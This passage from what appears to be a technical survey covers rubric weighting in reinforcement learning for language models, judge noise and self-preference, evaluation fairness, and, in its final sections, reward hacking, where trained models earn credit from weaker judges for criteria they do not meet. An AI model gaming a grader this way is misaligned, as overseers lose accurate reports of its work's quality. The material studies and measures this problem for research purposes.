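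Besides changing the weights, MetaRubric rewrites unclear criteria during training, trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one fact, gives extra reward when a second model can answer questions from the response, and checks that a response contains what it gets credit for. The table gives accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts, and the accuracy score on HealthBench's hard subset. Dr. GRPO is a modified version of GRPO.

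| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

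MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO in all 21 of the paper's comparisons, and its headline result is a gain of 20.4 points for Gemma on PubMedQA. But Dr. GRPO, a stronger competitor than ordinary GRPO, gained 19.2 points on the same test without any of MetaRubric's changes. MetaRubric's scores in the table range from 0.3 points below Dr. GRPO's to 1.8 points above.

The ablations bear more directly on the weights. Fan and Yoon trained one version with the criteria and weights frozen and the other parts of the method left in place. They also took the rubric from the end of a MetaRubric run and used it unchanged to train a fresh model. These are the scores for the 4B Qwen models, with MMOral-OPG, a set of questions about dental X-rays, as the second test:

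| Training | HealthBench, hard subset | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| GRPO with the initial rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| MetaRubric with criteria and weights frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Final rubric used from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Full MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |

Changing the rubric during training added 3.2 points on one test and 4.4 on the other. Fan and Yoon also froze the criteria and the weights separately. Rewriting the criteria mattered more on HealthBench and changing the weights mattered more on the dental questions, so the weight changes seem to add something beyond the new criteria.

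The final rubric recovered only 5% of the full method's gain on HealthBench and 21% on the dental questions. Fan and Yoon argue that emphasis has to follow the model's current errors, and that priorities from late in training may teach the wrong things to a model that is just starting. This fits the idea behind weakness weighting, but the weights can't fully explain the result, since none of them moved by more than 20%. Training had also rewritten 45% of the HealthBench criteria and 61% of those for dental images. Oddly, the final rubric and the frozen version both did worse than ordinary GRPO with the initial rubric. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

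### Weighting by disagreement: POW3R

In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) first measured how many criteria a model can learn from. They had two untrained models write groups of answers to 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and their own set of questions about images. For 17% to 26% of the criteria, every answer in a group passed, and for another 20% to 33%, every answer failed. The weights people had assigned were almost unrelated to how much the verdicts varied, and about half of the most heavily weighted criteria gave no signal.

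POW3R multiplies each human weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5. The factor depends on how the spread of a criterion's verdicts compares with the average spread in its category, such as completeness or visual reasoning. POW3R calculates the factor from answers in earlier passes through the data, and each update moves it only a fifth of the way to its new value. Each category's total weight stays the same, so it can't lose influence because the model has mastered it.

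Keeping the categories equal is important to how POW3R works. Within a single category, taking weight off criteria that all answers meet or all answers fail only scales up the remaining differences in reward, and GRPO cancels this when it divides by the standard deviation. Moving the weight does have an effect across categories. If a category has ten equally weighted criteria and every answer fails nine of them, the tenth controls only 10% of the category's weight. POW3R raises that to about 20%, so the tenth criterion counts for more against criteria in other categories.

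POW3R beat fixed weights by 1.6 to 3.1 points on HealthBench's hard questions and by 1.7 to 2.1 points on the image questions, with three models tested on each set. A little under half of that gain came from giving every category equal weight, which requires no information about the answers. POW3R did best in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same scores in between a quarter and two fifths as many training steps. Those ratios are rough because the evaluations were at least 83 steps apart. Each result averages three training runs, which makes it better supported than most of the evidence in this area.

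Two other groups have tested POW3R. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, trained a 4B Qwen model on four datasets and found that POW3R scored 0.9 points higher than plain GRPO on new prompts from the same datasets. DIVA, which also weights criteria by their spread, scored 0.7 points lower than plain GRPO on the weighted score. Each condition had only one run.

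The result in Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, was worse. They trained an 8B Qwen model on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested it on a different set, HealthBench's hard questions, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Late in training, these were the averages:

| | Fixed weights | POW3R |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the stronger judge | 28.2% | 27.0% |
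| Criteria that only the training judge accepted | 40.4% | 42.2% |
| Best score at any point in training | 31.2% | 31.0% |

POW3R peaked at about the same level as fixed weights but then declined more. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model may be learning to satisfy the criteria on which answers differ only superficially, and that giving those criteria extra weight speeds this up. Their version also lacked two parts of the original. The training rubrics had no categories to balance, and the factors responded immediately to the current answers instead of changing gradually. Without categories, taking weight from unanimous criteria had no effect on GRPO's standardised rewards. This removed one of POW3R's main benefits and left only its preference for evenly split criteria.

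Yazdani and colleagues' own method improved the hard criteria without giving them extra weight in advance. It borrows from test theory and treats each criterion as an exam question, with a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The reward is the level of overall quality that best explains an answer's pattern of passes and failures, so two answers with the same number of points can earn different rewards. On the medical and science datasets, the method beat plain GRPO by 2.8 to 5.6 points on every group of medium, hard and very hard criteria. The overall gain was 1.7 points for the main model but close to zero for two others. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, so it would not suit a rubric where originality and craft conflict.

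### When every answer fails

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* that changing the weights cannot help with a requirement that none of the sampled answers meets. Their method, RSRL, therefore changes the answers as well as the credit they receive.

RSRL first groups the criteria from thousands of science questions into six capabilities, such as mechanistic explanation and the assessment of evidence. Before each update, the model writes four trial answers to a question. RSRL combines their scores with the model's record on other questions and calculates how far each capability falls below a threshold of 0.75:

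$$h = \max\left(0, \frac{0.75 - S}{0.75}\right).$$

A capability with a score of $S = 0.45$ has a deficit of 0.4. The capability with the largest deficit becomes the target for that question. If few or none of the trial answers have any success on the target, RSRL guides the model on half of the next eight answers by shifting its word choices toward those that a description of the capability makes more likely. Training still uses the original question, so the model has to learn to answer without this guidance.

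RSRL then gives extra credit to answers that do well on the target capability. A guard rejects the adjustment if it would move an answer ahead of one that is better on both the ordinary score and the target capability.

In tests with a 4B Qwen model, RSRL scored 71.9 on ResearchQA, compared with 69.4 for ordinary rubric training, and 47.6 against 45.2 on GPQA-Diamond. On new questions from its own training collection, the gap was only 0.08 points. Huang and colleagues also tracked 128 development questions and removed each part of the method in turn:

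| Training | Weakest capability at the end | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric training | 47.1 | 54.3 |
| RSRL without guided answers | 43.6 | 48.4 |
| RSRL without extra credit for the target | 42.2 | 48.5 |
| Full RSRL | 49.4 | 55.4 |

Full RSRL did best, and the three capabilities that were strong at the start all improved despite the focus on weaknesses. But training with either part alone scored about six points lower than ordinary rubric training, which uses neither. In a separate check on 900 questions, guidance at the standard strength raised the target capability's score by an average of only 0.17 points out of 100. It is hard to see how removing guidance with such a small effect could lower the overall score by seven points, and differences between training runs may account for much of the drop.

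A simpler method leaves the reward unchanged and uses feedback to direct the model's attention to its weaknesses. *RISE-RL* (2026) multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of answers that fail it and gives the model the top few criteria as feedback. A criterion with a weight of 5 that six of eight answers fail gets a priority of 30, ahead of one with a weight of 3 that all eight fail, which gets 24. The weights keep their original meaning, and a criterion that every answer fails can still guide the next attempt.

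### Why the results differ

Early in training, MetaRubric gives extra weight to a criterion that few answers meet because failures are common, and POW3R often gives it some extra weight because the answers differ. If no answer meets the criterion, MetaRubric still raises its weight, but this has no effect. POW3R lowers the weight, and RSRL tries to produce an answer that meets the criterion. Which method looks best will therefore depend partly on how often the model being trained succeeds by chance.

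The stage of training also matters. In the Rubric Dropout experiment, POW3R's reward on the training prompts was already around 98% of the maximum when its test scores fell behind. With so few failures left, many of the remaining differences between answers' scores could come from the judge's mistakes, which weighting by spread would amplify. Tyagi and colleagues tested at an earlier stage, when scores were far from the maximum, and mostly on prompts like those used in training. Their final judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also closely related to the training judge, GPT-5.4-nano, so both may miss flaws that Claude would catch.

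MetaRubric is partly protected against this problem because it checks for evidence before awarding credit, while POW3R accepts the judge's verdicts as they are. MetaRubric also changes the weights less, shifting the ratio between two criteria by a factor of at most 1.44, compared with about 2.2 in POW3R. Nobody has yet trained the same model with the same rubric and judge under both rules, so the published scores don't isolate the effect of weighting by failures instead of disagreement.

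## Measurement problems caused by weighting weaknesses

Weighting a rubric toward known weaknesses can distort scores even when nobody tries to exploit the rubric. The dimensions given extra weight are often the hardest to judge, and the weights suit one version of one model.

### Noise

Every score contains some error from the judge, and the weights determine how much of it reaches the total. If the weights add up to 1 and the errors on different dimensions are independent, the variance of the total's error is

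$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the judge's error on dimension $i$.

This example uses Anthropic's four dimensions for web pages and invented error figures. The judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 for craft and functionality, where a judge can point to faults, and 0.9 for design quality and originality, which depend more on taste. With equal weights, the total's error has a standard deviation of √0.1125, or about 0.34. With weights of 0.1 each for craft and functionality and 0.4 each for design quality and originality, it rises to √0.261, or about 0.51.

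However, the weights also magnify real differences on the weak dimensions. If the errors are normally distributed, these are the chances that the judge gives the higher total to the worse of two pages:

| How the better page differs | Equal weights | Weakness weights |
|---|---|---|
| One point better on both design quality and originality | 15% | 13% |
| One point better on both craft and functionality | 15% | 39% |

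The weights hardly affect how well the total score detects a better design, but they make it a poor measure of craft and functionality. Those two dimensions have so little weight that errors in the noisy dimensions hide differences in them.

The best remedy is to collect more scores for the heavily weighted criteria. Averaging three independent scores for design quality and originality, with one score each for the other two, would reduce the total's error to 0.30, which is lower than with equal weights and single scores. But averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, including, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out, any error that several judges share. If every judge is half a point too lenient on both design quality and originality, the total is 0.25 points too high with equal weights and 0.40 too high with the weakness weights, regardless of the number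 of judges.

### Judges that share the generator's blind spots

A judge is most likely to make such an error when it is the same model as the generator, or a closely related one. A model that builds bland pages because it can't tell bland from original will also be a poor judge of originality. In early runs of Anthropic's application builder, the judge found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Its grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of reading its logs and rewriting its prompt.

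No experiment here has directly tested whether judges are least reliable on the dimensions where a related generator is weakest. The closest evidence concerns factual correctness. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had six models answer 160 questions about business and finance and 40 about mathematics and reasoning. Three analysts marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the cases without a clear verdict. Five of the models then judged whether the answers were correct. The table shows the judges' agreement with the analysts (1 is perfect) on questions they had answered correctly themselves and on questions they had not.

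| Judge | Judge had been right | Judge had been wrong | Wrong, but given its own answer as a reference | Wrong, but given a human reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Three of these four judges were much less reliable on questions they had got wrong than on questions they had got right, while Yi was weak on both. A human reference answer helped all four a great deal, but one written by the judge itself helped little, presumably because it often contained the same mistake. References written by models are riskier. When Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, they found 15 wrong or inconsistent.

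These models are now old, and the margins of error for GPT-4o's scores on questions it got wrong are about 0.12. The remedy also does not work as well for matters of taste, because a prompt like "design a museum website" has no correct answer. The closest equivalent is a set of outputs that people have scored for originality.

A related problem is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than the quality of that output deserves. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked during their work. Each then scored all eight answers to every question on five criteria and ranked them, without seeing which model had written which. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average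 rank the other seven gave it, so that a model would not appear biased simply because it wrote better answers.

On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a sample of 100 questions judged without a rubric, the average gap was 1.26. Naming the model that wrote each answer made the gap slightly smaller, so hiding the names offers little protection. The judges may be responding to a familiar style or a shared idea of what a good answer contains. Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings against doctors' opinions, so the results show that the rankings differ but not which are right.

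Programs can settle that question for some tasks. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models write code for 177 problems and then judge whether each program would pass each of its tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as a pass when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a few models had no clear bias. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so its average accuracy would have given little hint of the problem.

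A strong model's remaining failures may be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges had misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three groups where it had failures to judge.

On HealthBench, where no program can check the criteria, the majority verdict of five judges served as the reference. After correcting for general leniency, the extra credit judges gave their own answers reached 10.9 points out of 100 for Gemma 3 4B and 4.6 for GPT-5. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. Weighting toward weaknesses can therefore increase this bias when it moves weight from checkable dimensions to subjective ones.

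Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, found much less bias. They selected 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health and had three judges grade answers from 20 models. Once they corrected for each judge's severity, self-preference fell to about zero for all three, and the judges ranked the models almost identically. The two results are compatible, since the one judge that both teams used, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave itself a bonus of only about one point in Pombal and colleagues' test. Self-preference seems to vary widely between judges, so each one needs a separate check.

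Self-preference also depends on how the judge evaluates answers. Pombal and colleagues found much more of it when judges compared two outputs directly than when they checked criteria or gave a score. Ansari and colleagues' judges saw all the answers side by side, which may be one reason the effect they measured was so large. Raw scores can hide self-preference by making a judge seem harsh on its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, but ranked them above 94% of their competitors.

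The obvious remedy is to use a judge from another company. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a study of 37 models on nine benchmarks, including logic puzzles, mathematics and general knowledge. The study measured how much a judge helps when a model keeps producing answers until the judge accepts one. Judges from another model family helped most, and models judging their own answers helped least. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

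Using a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee independence, because unrelated models can make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model did better, getting 51% right against the Qwen model's 41%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which will make independent judges harder to find.

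A panel of judges from several model families reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests but did not eliminate it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that rewriting all the answers in one style also helps. That could work for accuracy, but on a dimension such as originality or clarity, the rewriting would remove part of what the judge is supposed to score. It is safest to compare the judge's scores with those of humans and an unrelated judge on each heavily weighted dimension separately, because an average over all dimensions could hide a large bias on the most important one.

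### Rubrics tuned to one model

Weights chosen to expose one model's weaknesses are unfair in a comparison with another model. In this invented example, model A has good craft and functionality, and model B has good design and originality:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Craft | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Functionality | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Design quality | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Originality | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Total, equal weights | 3.5 | 3.5 |
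| Total, weights of 0.4 on A's weak dimensions and 0.1 on the others | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Total, weights of 0.4 on B's weak dimensions and 0.1 on the others | 4.1 | 3.2 |

Each model scores below the other under weights designed around its own weaknesses. Neither result is wrong if the weights reflect what users need, but user needs can't be determined from a model's failures.

Research on this problem deals more with choosing test questions than with weighting them. Choosing only questions that a model fails is an extreme form of weakness weighting, because it gives every question the model passes a weight of zero. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four sets of language questions against each of 18 models in turn, removing the questions that simple classifiers built on that model could answer. The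 remaining questions were harder for nearly every model. But when the tested model and the filter were built on the same base model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

The filtering also kept a larger share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these questions may be ambiguous or have an incorrect reference answer. Weakness weights could cause a similar problem by emphasizing a dimension on which a model's low score partly reflects a vague anchor.

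Today's benchmarks more often filter questions with a panel of models. Li (2026) shows in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* why a panel member can't gain from its own vote. Suppose a panel of four keeps a question only if fewer than two members answer it correctly. If exactly one of the other three succeeds, the fourth member's answer decides. The panel keeps the question if the fourth member fails and drops it if that member succeeds, so every question kept by its vote counts against it. If an outside model took its place, the panel would keep some questions that the original member could answer.

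The size of the penalty depends on the panel. In simulations with past results on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, having a vote lowered a member's score by 4.07 points on a panel of eight and by 0.39 on a panel of 96. The penalty also affected scores on answers not used in the vote. When panels of eight voted on answers to one version of the prompts, members lost 1.24 points on the other version. When half of such a panel came from one family of models, non-voting models from that family scored about 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

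A lower score doesn't always change the ranking. Li examined the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, that remained after a filter by eight models and a later review. Among 35 models that scored at least 30% on them, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, about as many as in random selections of questions. The clear reversals all involved models derived from Llama 2, and four of the eight models used in the filter came from that family.

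Questions that defeat one model may be only slightly harder for others. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of how well models find errors in medical reasoning, has a hard subset of 700 samples. All come from questions that GPT-4o-mini got wrong in eight out of eight attempts, though three other filters also shaped the selection. Eight of nine leading models scored lower on this subset and one scored the same, but the average drop was only 1.5 points. *MedPRMBench* describes the subset as a model-dependent stress test.

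HealthBench Hard is a broader selection of 1,000 conversations that, according to Ravichandran and colleagues, were especially difficult for the leading models of the time, with average scores often near zero. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports that no model scored above 32 out of 100 when the benchmark was released, and many leading models scored 0. Those scores don't measure how well the models handled medical conversations in general, because the benchmark consists of cases they handled badly. The cases also seem to be hard for newer models, not only for those used to select them. In Flathers and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.620 on all the mental health conversations and 0.415 on the 119 that belong to HealthBench Hard.

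Phang and colleagues recommend testing against many models and not measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model that filtered it. Li adds that a benchmark should name the models on its panel, and that reports should list the results of those models and related ones separately. Similarly, anyone who sets weights by looking at model A's failures should disclose this whenever model A's scores appear beside model B's.

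### Neglect of the other dimensions

Putting extra weight on one dimension can reduce effort on another, even if the reward for the second stays the same. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studied how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks. For example, teachers paid for their pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

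A two-task version shows how this happens. A web designer puts effort $e_1$ into craft and $e_2$ into originality, and earns $w_1$ and $w_2$ for each unit. The cost of the effort is

$$\tfrac12 e_1^2 + \tfrac12 e_2^2 + c\,e_1e_2.$$

The last term makes the tasks compete. If $c$ is positive, each hour spent on one makes an hour on the other more costly, because the designer is already tired or short of time. The designer increases each kind of effort until another unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives

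$$e_1 = \frac{w_1 - c\,w_2}{1-c^2}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{w_2 - c\,w_1}{1-c^2},$$

as long as neither is negative. With $c = 0.5$, the results are:

| Reward for craft | Reward for originality | Effort on craft | Effort on originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Effort on craft drops to zero even though the reward for it never changes. The effect is stronger when the weights must add up to 1, because raising one weight lowers the others. With $c = 0.5$, the designer would stop putting effort into craft as soon as its weight fell to a third.

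Holmström and Milgrom also argue that incentives should be weaker when measures are noisy, whereas weakness weights often put the strongest incentives on the dimensions that are hardest to judge. This argument depends on workers disliking unpredictable pay, which has no clear counterpart in a language model. Their argument about competing tasks applies better to models. A model doesn't get tired, but a reply has limited length, a revision round has limited time, and a change that improves one quality can damage another.

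Dimensions don't always compete, however. If $c$ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and a higher reward for originality increases the effort on both. In the science experiment described earlier, three already strong capabilities also improved while training concentrated on weak ones. The practical answer is to keep scoring lightly weighted dimensions and set a minimum score for each. If craft falls whenever originality rises, the two are competing and the weights need review.

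### Weaknesses that go away

The weights can stay in a rubric after the weakness they were meant to correct is gone. When Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 in its application builder, the new model could do many tasks unaided that had previously needed the judge's checks, so the judge became an unnecessary expense for those tasks. Similarly, if a newer model had stopped making bland designs, a rubric written for the older one could still keep pushing it towards bold designs.

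New weaknesses can appear as well. In Flathers and colleagues' tests, the newest models from three companies scored lower on mental health conversations than their predecessors. Kimi K3 scored 0.568, down from its predecessor's 0.627, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591, down from Claude Opus 5's 0.620. The drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol was small enough to be doubtful. A developer who had stopped tracking these conversations because the older model handled them well would have missed the decline.

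Updating the weights keeps the emphasis on current weaknesses, but it makes totals from different versions of a model hard to compare. Suppose models A and B in the earlier table are successive versions of the same model. If the developer sets new weights for each version's weaknesses, the total rises from 2.9 to 3.2. If the old weights stay in place, it rises from 2.9 to 3.8. With equal weights, it doesn't change. None of these totals shows that design and originality each improved by 1.5 points while craft and functionality each fell by 1.5.

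### Separate rubrics for steering and reporting

Much of this trouble comes from using one total score both to decide what to improve and to measure the improvement, so it helps to use two rubrics. A *steering rubric* guides revision or training. Its weights can favour whatever the model currently does badly and change as the model changes. A *reporting rubric* measures progress and compares models. Its author sets the weights by importance, or makes them equal, before seeing any results, and applies the same weights to every model.

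Both rubrics can use the same dimensions and anchors, so the judge needs to score each output only once and the two totals differ only in their weights. For important comparisons, though, a second judge from a different model family should produce the reported scores, because the steering judge may have the same blind spots as the generator.

The reporting rubric will occasionally need changes too. *OckBench* (2025), which measures how efficiently models reason, allows refreshed versions of its question set but keeps version 1.0 for comparisons over time. A rubric's author can likewise freeze a numbered version and re-score a fixed set of outputs whenever the rubric changes, as after the pilot round.

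Every report should also give the average score on each dimension before weighting, along with the weights, the judge and the version of the rubric. Readers who care more about craft than originality can then calculate their own totals, and anyone can see whether the score on one dimension fell while the total rose. Unweighted scores still contain the judge's errors and biases, but these stay within the dimension where they arose, so people can find them by comparing the judge's scores with human scores.

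## How optimisation raises rubric scores without raising quality

A score can mislead even when nobody is trying to raise it. Training and revision make this worse because they favour anything that raises the score, including output that exploits the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises but quality stays the same or falls.

### Goodhart's law

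In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and each could affect the summaries of council meetings.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A judge's score is the real quality plus some error, so the summary with the top score probably had a lucky error as well as high quality. If quality and error both follow normal distributions and the error averages zero, the expected quality of a summary that scores $x$ is

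$$\mu + (x-\mu)\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality and $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. Suppose the average is 3 and $\sigma_q$ is 0.8. A summary that scores 4.5 has an expected quality of 4.2 if $\sigma_e$ is 0.4, but only 3.75 if it is 0.8. The summary with the top score is still the best bet, though not as good as it looks.

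*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a pattern that holds among ordinary outputs fails among extreme ones. In the pilot round, summaries with more dates and prices may have been more useful. A generator that keeps adding them could end up with a figure in every sentence, leaving residents unable to find the parking fee.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Clerks who read the minutes closely get the votes right and may also tend to cite item numbers. If a criterion rewards item numbers, a generator can add them without reading any more closely.

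*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from those of the person who set the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Similarly, a generator trained only on the judge's score might end every summary with an assurance that it reports all votes correctly, which could sway a careless judge but would tell residents nothing.

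Several of these usually happen together. Regressional noise alone can't make quality fall as the score rises, so if quality does fall, something else must be contributing.

Researchers saw such falls in learned reward models before rubrics became common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When they generated many answers and kept the one the smaller model liked best, the large model's score followed

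$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

$d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the damage builds up. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also reduced the damage. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep favouring length after it stops helping. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a reward model.

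Revision loops carry the same risk. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that reward hacking can arise without any training, when people select among outputs or revise a text against a score. In *GRACE-DS* (2026), AI agents worked on data science tasks under instructions to maximise a score for how they worked. When the agents could not see the criteria, that score rose by 0.003 and the quality of their results on hidden tests fell by 0.050. When they could see the criteria, the score rose by 0.014 and quality fell by 0.039. Both measures were typically between about 0.5 and 0.75, so the losses in quality were modest and the gains in score were very small.

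### Credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, is the most detailed study of this problem in rubric training. It separates the judge's mistakes from omissions in the rubric.

To study the judge's mistakes, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted yes/no criteria. They ran the training twice in each subject, changing only the judge. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but was not used in training. The weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

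Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the criteria that the training judge accepted now but had rejected at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

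Here is an invented case, with a reply about a toddler's fever:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, last check | Training judge, now | Panel members who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the warning signs that call for a doctor | 3 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Gives a dose suited to the child's weight | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Takes the child's age into account | 2 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Says how often to offer drinks | 1 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
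| Says when to take the temperature again | 1 | No | No | 0 |

The top three criteria are new credits, with a total weight of 8. Of these, the panel unanimously rejects only the dose credit, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The credit for the child's age doesn't count as wrong because one panel member accepts it. The drinks credit is wrong but isn't counted because it isn't new. In the Rubric Dropout experiment, Yang and colleagues used a simpler measure that also includes old credits.

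The rates in the four training runs were:

| Subject | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weaker judge, almost two thirds of the new credit the model received was undeserved. The judge's scores kept rising, while the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. HealthBench scores also rose and then fell, from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then to 27.7% by step 450. With the stronger judge, they reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weaker judge on larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

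The exploitation rate is a share, so it can also rise because real improvements have become rarer. That probably explains some of the increase, since the panel's scores had stopped improving, but not all of it, because the number of wrong credits also rose.

The panel can be wrong too. Compared with human experts, its members had a macro F1 of 79 to 81 out of 100, similar to the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B (about 80), and higher than GPT-4o-mini (75 to 76). Some of the credits from GPT-OSS-120B that the panel counted as wrong may therefore be the panel's mistakes, although requiring all three members to agree makes this less likely. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so we don't know how much the rates vary between runs.

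Across the four runs, they collected 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described why each had happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main types. The examples in this table are invented:

| The judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36% | Gives the dose and how often to repeat it | Only the dose |
| Treats something implied as if the reply had stated it | 35% | Explains why children should not take aspirin | A warning against aspirin, with no reason |
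| Accepts something on the same topic | 29% | Says that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C needs urgent care | A remark that young babies need extra attention |

The weaker judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the stronger one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Writing criteria with only one requirement each would therefore help with about a third of the mistakes. Fixing the rest would require a stricter judge or criteria that specify exactly what the answer must contain.

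### Credit that survives deletion

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon describe an extreme version of the problem, which they call *vacuous credit*. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The judge marks this criterion as met, even though the reply only mentions that guidelines differ between regions and never says how often to have checkups.

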